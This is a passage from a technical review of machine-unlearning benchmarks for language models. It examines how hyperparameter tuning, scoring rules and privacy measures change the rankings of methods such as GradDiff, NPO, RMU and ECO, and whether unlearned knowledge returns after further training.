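The best simple method on each model would rank high among the twenty published ones. NPO's 0.445 would come second on Llama, behind FLAT. NPO with the KL term would come fourth on Mistral at 0.566, behind RMU, WGA and a corrected version of UNDIAL. Refusal training's 0.700 would come third on Qwen, just behind ELM.

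This comparison favors the simple methods because it uses the best of the five, chosen after the results were known. A developer who had chosen NPO in advance would have come second on Llama and eighth on Qwen, and the Mistral model would have collapsed. NPO with the KL term would have come fourth on Llama and Mistral but fifteenth on Qwen, slightly below the untouched model. The Llama model's score before unlearning also differed between the two experiments, at 0.231 in one and 0.210 in the other, but this difference is too small to explain NPO's lead of 0.07 over SKU, the next method down.

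A bigger problem is that Yu and colleagues gave every method the same number of passes through the data and did not search for the best settings for each. Only three of the twenty published methods used the optimizer settings from their own releases. GradDiff's three collapses are therefore weak evidence against a well-tuned GradDiff, and the same is true for SimNPO. The results do show that most of the published methods had no advantage over the better simple ones when training was equal and untuned.

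A model can also have a high K-Score while retaining the knowledge it was meant to forget. Qwen scored 0.700 after refusal training, but the training had changed what the agent disclosed far more than what it could recognize. Given four options, it still chose the correct personal detail 86% of the time, compared with 13% for the retrained reference. A membership-inference attack also perfectly separated the forget set from text the model had never seen.

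### Why ECO scored higher

ECO scored 0.911 on Mistral and 0.920 on Qwen, well above all twenty published methods and about level with the retrained reference. Yu and colleagues left it out of the ranking and used it to show that a high score is possible. On Llama it counted as a collapse only because the original agent was already failing half the time, and ECO added 2.5 percentage points of breakdowns. In another version of the Llama test, where the original agent failed less often, ECO scored 0.906.

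ECO can beat the reference because the score compares retained behaviour with the original model's. Retraining shifts that behaviour slightly even when it works perfectly, while ECO leaves the weights unchanged and alters only the questions it blocks. The reference also gets a small leakage penalty of about 0.07 when a wrong answer shares parts with the right one, such as the format of a date or an address.

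These scores are an upper bound for ECO because the researchers gave it labels identifying which questions concerned the forget set. In real use, ECO's classifier would miss some of those questions and flag some harmless ones. The study's results for another method, O3, suggest how much such errors could matter. O3 switches off the added weights that hold the secret whenever a detector flags a question. With a perfect detector, nothing leaked. The leak rate rose to roughly 4% when the detector was right 95% of the time, 8% at 90%, and 35% when it was no better than chance.

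The scoring rule also helped ECO when the secrets were in a database. Most of its answers to forget-set questions then named a different person and gave that person's true details. The test counted these answers as successful forgetting because it searched only for the details of the person in the question. Counting disclosures about other people on the forget list would roughly double ECO's measured leakage there, to between 0.11 and 0.16.

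### Forgetting that further training reverses

Material that a model seems to have forgotten often returns after a little more training. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, used RMU to remove biology from a Llama model. Its accuracy on multiple-choice biology questions fell from 69.6% to 13.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because it often failed to choose an option. After they trained it on general web pages, its accuracy returned to 69.5%. The full run took 1,000 steps, but in most of their tests 100 were enough. The model could hardly have learned that much biology from so little general text, so most of the knowledge must have survived the unlearning.

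Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, saw the same pattern after 100 deletion requests in a row. Gradient ascent lowered a model's accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to 9.1%, and brief training on that set raised it back to 80.0%. The recovery alone proves little, because the model could have relearned the material from scratch. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) makes this objection to many such tests and recommends that they add as little new information to the model as possible.

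However, another result from the same experiment is harder to explain by fresh learning. Accuracy on retained material had also fallen from 65.5% to 6.2%, but it recovered to 65.0% after extra training on only the forget set. Gradient ascent had apparently disrupted the model's ability to produce its knowledge without destroying the knowledge.

Some forgetting is harder to reverse. At a higher learning rate, gradient ascent reduced both scores to zero and further training restored almost nothing, but the model was useless. Xu and colleagues came closest to lasting, targeted forgetting with a version of GradDiff that updates only the most influential weights. It lowered forget-set accuracy from 78.9% to 27.8%, and training on unrelated data raised it only to 31.5%. They call this result only "seemingly irreversible" because the test was milder than their main one, in which a tenth of the forget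 set was enough to restore performance. The model's accuracy on retained material also fell 12 points, to 53.5%.

### When an imperfect test can still rank methods

A defender of benchmarks can reply that a test doesn't have to prove removal to show that one method is better than another. Doshi and Stickland found that neither RMU nor LLMU, a method based on gradient ascent, truly removed the biology knowledge, but LLMU did far more damage to the model. On the Zephyr model, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 7.9 to 10.3 with RMU and to about two billion with LLMU, and no plausible flaw in the test would reverse that order.

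A ranking is therefore credible when the gap between two methods is much larger than the changes that known flaws can produce. On the multiple-choice test in *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, moving the correct answers improved GradDiff's result by 24 points, so a ten-point lead over it would mean little. The flaws also need to affect both methods about equally. Paired questions hurt refusal training and ECO far more than gradient ascent, so TOFU's retained scores don't show which of these methods would work best for users who mix topics. Multiple-choice tests can also hide differences between methods. In one WMDP question that *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* examines, NPO and RMU both changed the model's choice from B to D and so got the same credit, despite their different results on open-ended questions.

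K-Bench suggests that imperfect tests are better at identifying bad methods than at choosing the best one. Yu and colleagues repeated their test with six methods, three models and three random seeds. The choice of method explained 64% of the variation in scores, and another 24% came from methods doing better on some models than on others. Rankings on different models correlated at 0.77 to 0.94, and the methods that collapsed were largely the same, but the winner changed every time. With only six methods, a correlation of 0.77 or higher would arise by chance about one time in twenty, so even the agreement on the lower ranks needs to be confirmed in a larger test.

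General leaderboards for language models behave similarly. *BenchScope* (2026) examines a ranking based on six benchmarks. Removing one benchmark left the overall order nearly unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.946, and nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten, but the leader dropped to fourth.

This is a problem for papers that introduce new methods, because they usually claim first place, which is the least stable part of a ranking. On Mistral, RMU scored 0.726 and WGA scored 0.722, with one run each and 200 questions per set, which is effectively a tie. Larger gaps are more informative. In Yüce and colleagues' test, for example, adding a brake to GradDiff raised its TOFU score by 40 points. Changes in wording are unlikely to account for a gain that large, especially since the test already included paraphrases.

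Even a large and stable gap between methods applies only to the kind of access the test assumes. RMU did less damage than LLMU for users who can only ask questions. But further training returned Llama's biology accuracy to 69.5% after RMU and 71.3% after LLMU, so someone who can train the model would have found little difference in what the two methods had removed.

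## Whether the baselines were tuned as carefully as the new methods

Even a flawless test would favour a new method if its inventors tried more settings for it than for the baselines. They can easily do this without meaning to. Getting a new method to work takes many runs, and the inventors report one that went well, whereas they can run a baseline just once with its published settings.

### The best of many tries

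Suppose two methods are equally good, and each one's scores over a reasonable range of settings are normally distributed with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A researcher runs the old method once, at a typical setting, and gets about 0.60. The researcher then tries the new method at 27 settings, as many as each method got in the OpenUnlearning comparison, and reports the best score. One try has a 2.3% chance of scoring above 0.70, but 27 independent tries have a 46% chance of producing at least one such score, and the expected best score is about 0.70. On average, the new method would appear to win by about 0.10 only because the researcher tried more settings for it.

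More generally, the expected false gain is

σ × (cₙ − cₘ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores, n and m are the numbers of tries for the new and old methods, and cₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Tries | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 20 | 27 | 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| c | 0 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.35 | 1.87 | 2.00 | 2.25 |

Giving the old method five tries instead of one would cut the false gain from 0.10 to about 0.04. Raising the new method's tries from 27 to 50 would add only about 0.01. Giving a baseline only one try is therefore a much more serious problem than small differences between two real searches.

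Two of the assumptions make the false gain look too large. Neighbouring settings tend to give similar scores, so trying 27 settings on a grid produces less false gain than 27 independent tries would. Published defaults are also probably better than a typical setting, at least on the model and data they came from.

Assuming that scores are normally distributed can also understate the false gain from uneven tuning, because many unlearning runs either barely change the model or break it. If only one setting in four works, a single try fails 75% of the time, while seven independent tries all fail only 13% of the time. When the single try fails and one of the seven works, the false gain is the full difference in score between a failed run and a working one.

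It also matters why the scores vary. If they vary with the settings, the tuned new method does work better than the untuned old one, but the gain comes from the tuning, not the method. If they vary with the random seed, the gain is luck and will disappear when someone repeats the run with a different seed.

### When the learning rate picks the winner

*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example in models that read images as well as text. It compares nine unlearning methods on two such models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. The benchmark covers 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits, some to forget and some to retain. The score is average performance on the retained concepts minus average performance on the forgotten ones, measured on images and wordings not used in unlearning.

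On LLaVA, RMU clearly beat the KL variant of GradDiff when both used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, at which the KL variant seemed to do nothing. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, the KL variant won by a wide margin. A benchmark that used one learning rate for every method could therefore have ranked either one higher, depending on the rate. Of the eight earlier multimodal benchmarks that Chew and colleagues list, five used one configuration for all methods, two chose settings for each method, and one did not list its settings.

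They then searched four learning rates for each method that trains the model. On LLaVA, the best rate ranged from 10⁻⁶ for gradient ascent to 2 × 10⁻⁴ for refusal training, a factor of 200, so no shared rate could have suited both. A method can also fail at one rate and work at the next. When the task was to make Qwen forget fruits, refusal training worked only at the highest rate, and the three lower rates left accuracy on one test nearly unchanged after eight passes through the data.

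Separate hyperparameter searches did not settle whether RMU or the KL variant works better. Averaging the published results gives the KL variant 34.0 and RMU 17.9 on LLaVA, but 0.6 and 31.3 on Qwen. The KL variant's Qwen result may be due to the search range. Its best learning rate on LLaVA was 5 × 10⁻⁵, but the Qwen search went only up to 2 × 10⁻⁵ and selected that value. A search range can therefore be unfair to a method even when each method gets the same number of tries.

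With its own settings, GradDiff came first on LLaVA and second on Qwen, while NPO came last on both. MANU, a 2025 method that prunes neurons, had beaten GradDiff on an earlier benchmark with shared settings, but here it came sixth on LLaVA and fifth on Qwen. Tuning may not be the only reason for the change, because Chew and colleagues also used new test questions and knowledge from the models' original training. GradDiff also reduced LLaVA's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about retained images from 72.3% to 48.5%.

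They attribute part of this sensitivity to multimodal unlearning being harder than text-only unlearning, where a shared configuration is common. They did not test whether text-only methods are less sensitive, and there is some reason to doubt that they are. RMU came last when Wang and colleagues tested it on text, but came close to the top when Yüce and colleagues used a learning rate about 22 times higher, which they found through a search.

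### What recent papers did

Tuning practice in text-only papers ranges from default settings to a full search for every method. The papers that introduce SAGO and NSRU fall in the middle of this range. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAGO, which updates each weight using only the retain gradient where the forget and retain gradients point in opposite directions, and only the forget gradient elsewhere. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces NSRU, which trains the model to give a prepared safe reply and restricts weight changes to directions that matter little for the retain set.

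| Study and new method | Tuning of the baselines | Tuning of the new method | More tries for the new method? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kim and colleagues, CURE | Defaults for GradDiff, DPO, NPO and RMU; a search for ECO | Final values listed without a count of tries | Unclear |
| Ju and colleagues, NSRU | Recommended or default settings | Loss weights set for each benchmark; sweeps of the weights and adapter size on TOFU | Probably |
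| Xiao and colleagues, SAGO | Adjusted from defaults to match the other methods' forgetting | Same rule | Unclear |
| Tang and Khanna, CLReg | A search for each base method | Up to 20 further settings on top of the tuned base method | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues, UnlearningSoup | Seven runs per method | Two runs and eight quick checks | No |
| Yüce and colleagues, ATWU | 50 trials per method on a small model, then five on a larger one | Same | No |

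The WMDP results for RMU show how much tuning can matter. Ju and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues both used RMU on Zephyr-7B and reported MMLU scores. The target accuracy in the table is the model's score on the hazardous questions.

| Study | Method | Biology: target accuracy | Biology: MMLU points lost | Cybersecurity: target accuracy | Cybersecurity: MMLU points lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
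| Ju and colleagues | RMU | 24.7% | 34.8 | 26.6% | 34.8 |
| Ju and colleagues | NSRU | 27.3% | 1.2 | 27.7% | 0.2 |
| Xiao and colleagues | RMU | 28.0% | 9.7 | 27.7% | 2.0 |
| Xiao and colleagues | SAGO with SimNPO | 28.2% | 2.4 | 29.1% | 1.5 |

In the first study, NSRU preserves about 34 more points of MMLU than RMU. Compared with the second study's RMU, its advantage shrinks to about 8 points on biology and 2 on cybersecurity, at almost the same level of forgetting. Comparisons across papers are rough, but differences in evaluation are unlikely to explain such a large gap between the two RMU results.

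The RMU model in the first study was almost certainly broken. After unlearning cybersecurity, it scored exactly the same as the gradient-ascent model on all three measures (26.57% on the target questions, 22.95% on MMLU and 26.33% on related MMLU subjects). Two broken models would have identical scores if both always chose the same option letter. Ju and colleagues had followed RMU's original protocol, so using the settings a method's inventors recommend does not guarantee a working baseline.

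GradDiff did no better in their tests, scoring zero on TOFU for both retained answers and general utility. In Yüce and colleagues' search on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, GradDiff forgot much less but answered ordinary prompts about as well as the original model. The zeros in the first study are therefore weak evidence of what GradDiff can do.

Xiao and colleagues matched methods on forgetting and then compared what each model retained, which is a sensible way to handle the trade-off between the two. When a method needed it, they swept the weights of its two loss terms between 0.1 and 1. But accuracy on a multiple-choice test stops falling at about the guessing rate, even if unlearning continues. On biology, GradDiff scored 24.7% on the target test and 25.1% on MMLU, so the model was guessing on both. SAGO applied to the same objective scored 26.0% and 54.1%. The target scores are similar,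 but GradDiff may have gone well past the necessary amount of unlearning. A fairer match would use the gentlest GradDiff setting that still lowers target accuracy to the guessing rate.

Their other comparison, with PCGrad, is less vulnerable to this problem. PCGrad is an older technique that also reduces conflict between the two gradients, by removing the part of the forget gradient that opposes the retain gradient. Adding it to GradDiff on biology raised MMLU from 25.1% to 53.0%, and using SAGO instead raised the score only 1.1 points more. Across all the WMDP tests, SAGO led PCGrad by 0.4 to 1.2 points. Leads that small could easily come from the choice of settings, but SAGO's lead on RWKU was larger, at 3 to 13 points.

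In Kim and colleagues' TOFU test, GradDiff and NPO probably unlearned too much at their default settings. On indirect questions, GradDiff leaked the secret 2.1% of the time and NPO 3.2%, compared with 4.8% for CURE. But they scored 0.54 and 0.49 on retained questions, while CURE scored 0.995. A search over settings could have found ones that forget less and keep more of the retained knowledge. Those settings would probably still not have matched CURE's score on retained questions, because CURE leaves the original weights alone and rewrites only the answers it flags.

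Tang and Khanna allowed their new term 20 extra settings. If the spread is 0.05, those settings would produce an expected false gain of about 0.09, more than most of the gains they report. But the calculation also predicts that a method only as good as the baseline would win with its best setting and lose with about half of the others, whereas 14 of the term's 16 variants won.

Extra tuning attempts take very little compute when a method needs no training. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) presents GUARD-IT, which steers a model's activations when a question resembles the forget set. Turani and colleagues chose the layer and strength by testing ten strengths at each layer, with one evaluation per pair. On the 1% TOFU task with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, GUARD-IT scored 0.58 and came second to CEU, which scored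 0.62. Tuning GUARD-IT's settings jointly raised its score to 0.64, which would have put it first. Turani and colleagues left the higher score out of their main tables, but less careful researchers could have presented it as their main result.

### The cost of a full search

Full searches are rare partly because they take a lot of compute. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, seven tuning runs took Yang and colleagues 4.8 GPU-hours for GradDiff and 8.4 for NPO. At that rate, 27 trials would take about 18 GPU-hours for GradDiff and 32 for NPO. Tuning ten baselines with 27 trials each, on three models of that size and two forget sets, would take between 1,100 and 1,900 GPU-hours.

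Researchers can't tell from the training loss which run is going well, so they have to finish each run and test the model. They also can't safely reuse settings from an earlier experiment. Yang and colleagues found that Qwen models were more prone than Llama models to unlearn too much under the same settings.

The type of knowledge also affects how well a given setting works. Chew and colleagues ran NPO with identical settings on real facts the model had learned in its original training and on invented facts it had learned in fine-tuning. Performance on the invented facts collapsed within the first pass through the data but fell much more slowly on the real ones. Settings that look right on TOFU may therefore be too weak for knowledge that a model learned from the web.

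Giving every method the same number of runs doesn't mean they are all tuned equally thoroughly. Yang and colleagues gave each method seven runs on TOFU. Excluding random seeds, their search ranges contain 9 combinations of settings for GradDiff, 18 for NPO and 81 for SatImp, so seven runs cover most of GradDiff's range and very little of SatImp's. This favours simple methods. They also searched over random seeds, so every method's best score partly reflects luck.

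### Mixing models instead of training more of them

UnlearningSoup replaces most of the training runs with mixtures of models that already exist. The saving is possible because testing is so much cheaper than training. Measuring extraction strength on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model took about 3 seconds, compared with at least 10 minutes for an unlearning run. The method rates each mixture by its distance from a perfect result:

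D = 100 × √(E_F² + (1 − E_R)²)

where E_F and E_R are the extraction strengths on the forget and retain sets. A perfect model has E_F = 0, E_R = 1 and D = 0. A model with E_F = 0.1 and E_R = 0.7 has D = 31.6. The faster of the method's two versions works as follows.

1. Unlearn twice with the method's recommended settings and two random seeds, giving weights θ₁ (the better model) and θ₂.
2. Mix θ₁ with the original weights θ₀. Search for the best share by repeatedly narrowing the range, and keep the best mixture found.
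3. Mix that result with θ₂ in the same way.

The final weights are

(1 − t)s θ₀ + ts θ₁ + (1 − s)θ₂

where t and s are the shares found in steps 2 and 3. If a run has gone too far, mixing in some of the original model does roughly what a lower learning rate or fewer passes would have done, without another run. This is the same idea as Wang and colleagues' calibration, except that the search looks for the best balance where calibration aims at a fixed retained score. Mixing the two unlearned models can also cancel errors that are particular to one run.

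Yang and colleagues describe the method's limits using a simplified model of how scores change with the weights. If every run has unlearned too little, mixing them cannot produce enough forgetting. If a run has collapsed, mixing it with the original model removes the forgetting along with the damage.

The slower version is for researchers who have already run a search. It starts with the best of the seven models and adds the others in order of quality, giving better models more weight. It keeps each addition only if the mixture doesn't get worse. This adds less than 2% to the computation needed for the TOFU search, while the faster version cuts that computation by about 70%.

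The table shows the effect of the faster version on the 10% TOFU task. The first figure in each cell comes from the seven-run search and the second from mixing. The score combines several measures of forgetting and retention, and the original models already get about 5 because they retain so much. BS-T, the highest-scoring of the newer methods in the study, also suppresses likely alternatives to each unwanted token.

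| Model | GradDiff | NPO | SimNPO | BS-T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 1B | 6.12 → 7.36 | 5.72 → 7.08 | 6.89 → 7.10 | 7.81 → 8.15 |
| Llama 3B | 5.64 → 7.78 | 6.19 → 7.29 | 7.11 → 7.35 | 8.39 → 8.45 |
| Llama 8B | 6.23 → 7.19 | 6.62 → 6.82 | 7.12 → 7.32 | 8.06 → 8.23 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 6.32 → 7.18 | 5.46 → 6.58 | 6.21 → 6.84 | 7.58 → 7.91 |
| Qwen 3B | 6.37 → 7.29 | 5.77 → 6.73 | 6.70 → 7.13 | 7.97 → 8.22 |
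| Qwen 7B | 6.01 → 7.16 | 6.83 → 7.05 | 7.04 → 7.17 | 8.08 → 8.25 |

GradDiff gained 1.21 points on average and BS-T only 0.22, so seven runs had left GradDiff much further below the score it could reach. The average gap between them fell by just over half, from 1.87 to 0.88. BS-T still led on every model, even though its search range had four times as many combinations as GradDiff's.

Mixing also changed the order of the older methods. After the ordinary search, NPO beat GradDiff on three of the six models and SimNPO beat it on five. After mixing, GradDiff beat NPO on all six, and SimNPO stayed ahead of GradDiff on only two, once by 0.005. Much of the apparent advantage of NPO and SimNPO on this score came from default settings that were already close to their best.

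The gaps narrowed less on other tests. On WMDP, BS-T's lead over GradDiff in MMLU accuracy fell from 8.2 points to 4.8, at about equal levels of forgetting. On MUSE, its lead in retained knowledge fell from 17.9 to 16.4 for the books and from 15.6 to 14.4 for the news articles.

GPT-4o's ratings of the TOFU answers hardly moved closer together after mixing. On a scale of 0 to 10, the average gap between GradDiff and BS-T fell from 7.3 to 6.5, and GradDiff's answers were still rated only between 0.5 and 2.2. However, GPT-4o was instructed to give high marks for relevance only to answers that refuse, and to penalize invented facts. A retrained reference model usually gives a fluent wrong guess, so it would lose marks both for relevance and for inventing facts.

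### How much unequal tuning explains

The largest reported leads are the least trustworthy. When a new method beats RMU or GradDiff by 30 points because the baseline scores at chance, most of the lead probably comes from the baseline's settings. For example, substituting another group's RMU run removes at least three-quarters of NSRU's lead on WMDP.

UnlearningSoup suggests that tuning explains a smaller share of a newer method's lead over a working GradDiff. Mixing models from existing runs closed about half of BS-T's lead on TOFU, 40% on WMDP and less than a tenth on MUSE. These figures are only a rough guide to the effect of tuning, since mixing isn't the same as a longer search and can produce models that no single run would reach.

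Some gains are too large to be explained by extra tuning trials. Yüce and colleagues gained 40 points by adding a brake to GradDiff, and they gave both methods the same number of trials. Even if the version with the brake had been given 27 trials and plain GradDiff only one, scores would have needed a standard deviation of 20 points for the extra trials to produce that gain.

Equal tuning doesn't settle whether GradDiff or NPO is better. NPO scored higher on TOFU when Yüce and colleagues searched equally over settings for both methods. In UnlearningSoup, GradDiff scored higher on all six models after mixing, but GPT-4o rated the mixed NPO model's answers as better on five of the six. More tuning could improve both methods, but it couldn't determine whether GradDiff's higher statistical score should count for more than NPO's better answers.

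## Whether the scoring rule decides the winner

The OpenUnlearning comparison shows how much a ranking can depend on which scores count. Dorna and colleagues ran eight methods on the 10% TOFU task with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. GradDiff ranked last when they combined the scores one way and first when they combined them the other way.

### Two rankings of the same models

Each model gets three scores between 0 and 1, where higher is better. The forgetting score combines four measures of what the model still knows about the forget set, including extraction strength. The privacy score measures how closely the results of four membership-inference attacks match those for the retrained reference. The utility score combines TOFU's model utility with a check that answers about the forgotten authors aren't gibberish.

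| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Total | Total without privacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Refusal training | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| DPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
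| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |
| Retrained reference | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

AltPO trains the model to prefer plausible false answers that the model itself generated. UNDIAL trains the model to match its own earlier predictions, adjusted to make the true answer less likely.

Both totals are harmonic means. With all three scores, the total is

3 / (1/forgetting + 1/privacy + 1/utility)

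SimNPO's total is 3 / (3.13 + 1.59 + 1.00), or about 0.53. GradDiff's privacy score is 0.00327 before rounding, so its total is 3 / (1.03 + 306 + 1.27), or just under 0.01. The privacy term makes up more than 99% of that denominator, so even perfect forgetting and utility would barely change the total. Without the privacy term, GradDiff scores 2 / (1.03 + 1.27) = 0.87 and SimNPO scores 2 / (3.13 + 1.00), or just under 0.49. The rest of the ranking also changes, and the rank correlation between the two orders is about −0.6.

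Counting privacy drops GradDiff from first place to second, and using a harmonic mean instead of an ordinary average drops it from second to last. The ordinary average of the three scores would put SimNPO first at 0.65 and GradDiff second at 0.59. To put SimNPO ahead of GradDiff, privacy would need a weight of only 0.3% in a weighted harmonic mean, compared with about 26% in a weighted ordinary average.

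A harmonic mean makes sense if a model that fails on privacy is unacceptable however well it does elsewhere. But it magnifies small differences between scores near zero. Cai, Choi and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with the same software and base model in *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning*. NPO's forgetting and utility scores hardly changed, but its privacy score fell from 0.06 to 0.01, and its total fell from 0.15 to 0.02. The exact order of the methods at the bottom of the three-score ranking therefore means little.

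### Why a higher forgetting score can be worse

The retrained reference scores only 0.31 on forgetting, because any fluent model can predict much of a true answer's wording. In the TOFU tests in *Spectral Unlearning* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the reference correctly predicted 61% of the tokens in forget-set answers when given the preceding tokens. GradDiff's score of 0.97 requires each of the score's four parts to be at least 0.89, so its model can predict hardly any of those tokens and has lost the ability to predict ordinary wording as well as the facts.

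The privacy score penalizes this kind of damage because an abnormally high loss exposes the forget set to membership inference, as an abnormally low loss does. GradDiff's privacy score is 0.003, lower than the model's score of 0.10 before unlearning.

When the privacy score is left out, the total no longer penalizes over-forgetting. Dorna and colleagues' second table repeats 0.58 as the reference model's total, but that model's two remaining scores give about 0.47. With the corrected total, six of the eight methods rank above the reference model, which they are supposed to imitate.

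Forgetting can also be scored by distance from the reference. Each method's gaps from the reference in forgetting and utility add up to 0.02 for SimNPO, the smallest total of the eight, and 0.86 for GradDiff, the largest. If forgetting more than the reference counts as an error, SimNPO beats GradDiff even without a privacy test. The reversal depends more on that judgement than on membership inference.

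Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, show mathematically why GradDiff goes too far. They write its objective as the retain loss minus ρ times the forget loss, with both losses divided by the size of the whole dataset. Setting ρ to 0 gives ordinary retraining, and any positive ρ moves the solution away from it. In linear regression with one example to forget, the error on that example is

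e / (1 − ρk)

where e is the retrained model's error and k measures how distinctive the example is compared with the retained data. Suppose k is 0.5 and the retrained model is off by 2 units. Their formulas then give an error of 1.33 for the original model and 4 for GradDiff with ρ = 1. As ρk approaches 1, the error grows without limit.

On the 10% TOFU task, the retain set is nine times as large as the forget set, and GradDiff averages the loss over each set separately. A retain weight of 1 therefore corresponds to ρ = 9, and a weight of 10, the highest Dorna and colleagues tried, corresponds to ρ = 0.9. These numbers are only a rough guide, because language models aren't linear and training stops well before the optimum. They suggest that GradDiff comes close to the reference only if training stops as the model passes near it.

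### Choosing settings without privacy

Dorna and colleagues gave each method 27 tuning trials, although the settings they list allow only 20 combinations for GradDiff and 24 for SimNPO. They picked each method's best run by the harmonic mean of forgetting and utility. They left privacy out of that score because measuring it requires a retrained model and unseen text of the same kind as the forget set, and a developer with a real deletion request usually has neither.

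That is a sensible reason, but it put GradDiff at a disadvantage. A GradDiff run that matched the retrained reference exactly would have scored about 0.47 in the search and lost to the over-forgetting run, which scored 0.87. The chosen run was then ranked on three scores, including privacy, which the search had left out. GradDiff's last place is therefore a fair result for that run but not for the method.

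GradDiff could have won without a good privacy score. With the same forgetting and utility scores, a privacy score of about 0.3 would have put it ahead of SimNPO, and 0.35 would have tied it with the reference. The three-score total still rewards a model for forgetting more than the reference does, so a model with poor privacy could beat the reference. But a GradDiff run with better privacy would probably also have a lower forgetting score.

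Like Dorna and colleagues, Cai and colleagues ignored privacy when tuning their new method, ROSU. ROSU forgets by moving the weights only in directions that, to a first approximation, leave the retain loss unchanged. Of the seven values they tried for one setting, the one they chose had the lowest privacy score, 0.74, while two others reached 1.00 with nearly the same forgetting. Choosing by the total score would have raised that total only from 0.58 to 0.60, because ROSU's privacy was already fairly good.

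Their results show the same reversal. When all three scores were counted, ROSU ranked first of eleven methods and GradDiff ranked last. Without the privacy score, GradDiff would rank first at 0.87 and ROSU eighth at 0.52. RMU also beat SimNPO in their three-score ranking, 0.54 to 0.49, so SimNPO's lead of 0.01 in the original comparison is too small to rely on.

### A search that counts privacy

Choi and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether a different search would make GradDiff competitive. They tried nine learning rates for each method on each task and judged the results by a total score that includes privacy. The table gives the totals with AdamW, the usual optimizer, averaged over three random seeds.

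| Llama model and share forgotten | GradDiff | NPO | RMU | Retrained reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1B, 5% | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| 1B, 10% | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 3B, 5% | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| 3B, 10% | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

GradDiff no longer fails completely, but it scores below RMU on all four tasks and below NPO on three. NPO had also failed on privacy in OpenUnlearning, so a search that takes privacy into account helps competing methods too.

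On the 10% task with the 1-billion-parameter model, GradDiff's privacy score was 0.78. This isn't comparable with OpenUnlearning's 0.003, because Choi and colleagues use a more lenient scale. Their score is 1 minus the difference between an attack's success on the unlearned model and its success on the reference model, measured by AUC. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a model that had forgotten far too much would give an AUC of 0. The reference's AUC averages between 0.39 and 0.51, depending on the attack, so even a model that had forgotten far too much would have a privacy score of almost 0.6. GradDiff's 0.78 is only about halfway between that and a perfect score of 1.

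GradDiff's larger problem on this task was low utility, at 0.45 compared with 0.59 for NPO and 0.61 for the reference. If the scoring rule left out privacy, the scores would be 0.50 for GradDiff, 0.62 for NPO and 0.61 for RMU, so GradDiff loses on this task with or without privacy.

Choi and colleagues' best GradDiff run on this task used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a retain weight of 1. Dorna and colleagues' search included that combination, so they probably had a similar run but chose one that forgot more.

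This doesn't settle what GradDiff can do, because Choi and colleagues kept the retain weight at 1. A higher weight might protect utility, and GradDiff did well on privacy when AILS-NTUA used it to win the SemEval competition. The optimizer also matters. On the 10% task with the 3-billion-parameter model, GradDiff produced almost no forgetting with AdamW. Switching to SOAP, which accounts for how the weights in a matrix are related, raised its total from 0.38 to 0.61, but NPO reached 0.73 with SOAP. A search that counted privacy would therefore probably raise GradDiff's score a lot without putting it first.

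OpenUnlearning also has a community leaderboard where users can add their own results. Different people tuned these entries in different ways, so they can't replace one search that applies the same rule to every method.

### Which rule suits which purpose

When the goal is to delete personal data, the score should include privacy, and more forgetting should raise the score only up to the level of the reference. Leaving privacy out can make weak methods look successful. In *MUSE*, most of the eight methods tested reduced verbatim copying and knowledge of the texts, but only one avoided severe privacy leakage.

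A good membership-inference result isn't enough, however. Dorna and colleagues tested four attacks on 30 models trained on the forget set's facts and 30 trained without them. Three of the attacks separated the two groups well, with AUCs of 0.92 or 0.93. But the results often changed when they compressed an unlearned model or briefly retrained it. On a combined measure of stability under both changes, the four attacks scored between 0.48 and 0.57, while extraction strength scored 0.79.

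A test for personal data should therefore also check whether the data comes back. In *PrivUn* (2026), GradDiff and NPO reduced direct retrieval of personal details from 14.5% to below 0.5%. After fine-tuning on 50 examples, the GradDiff model revealed 53% of the details and the NPO model 57%, compared with 13% for the retrained reference. The GradDiff model was fine-tuned for ten passes and the other two for three, so its figure may be somewhat inflated. RMU, also after ten passes, came much closer to the reference at 18%, but its question-answering score had fallen from 27.4 to 8.4. OpenUnlearning's ranking doesn't include a recovery test under either rule.

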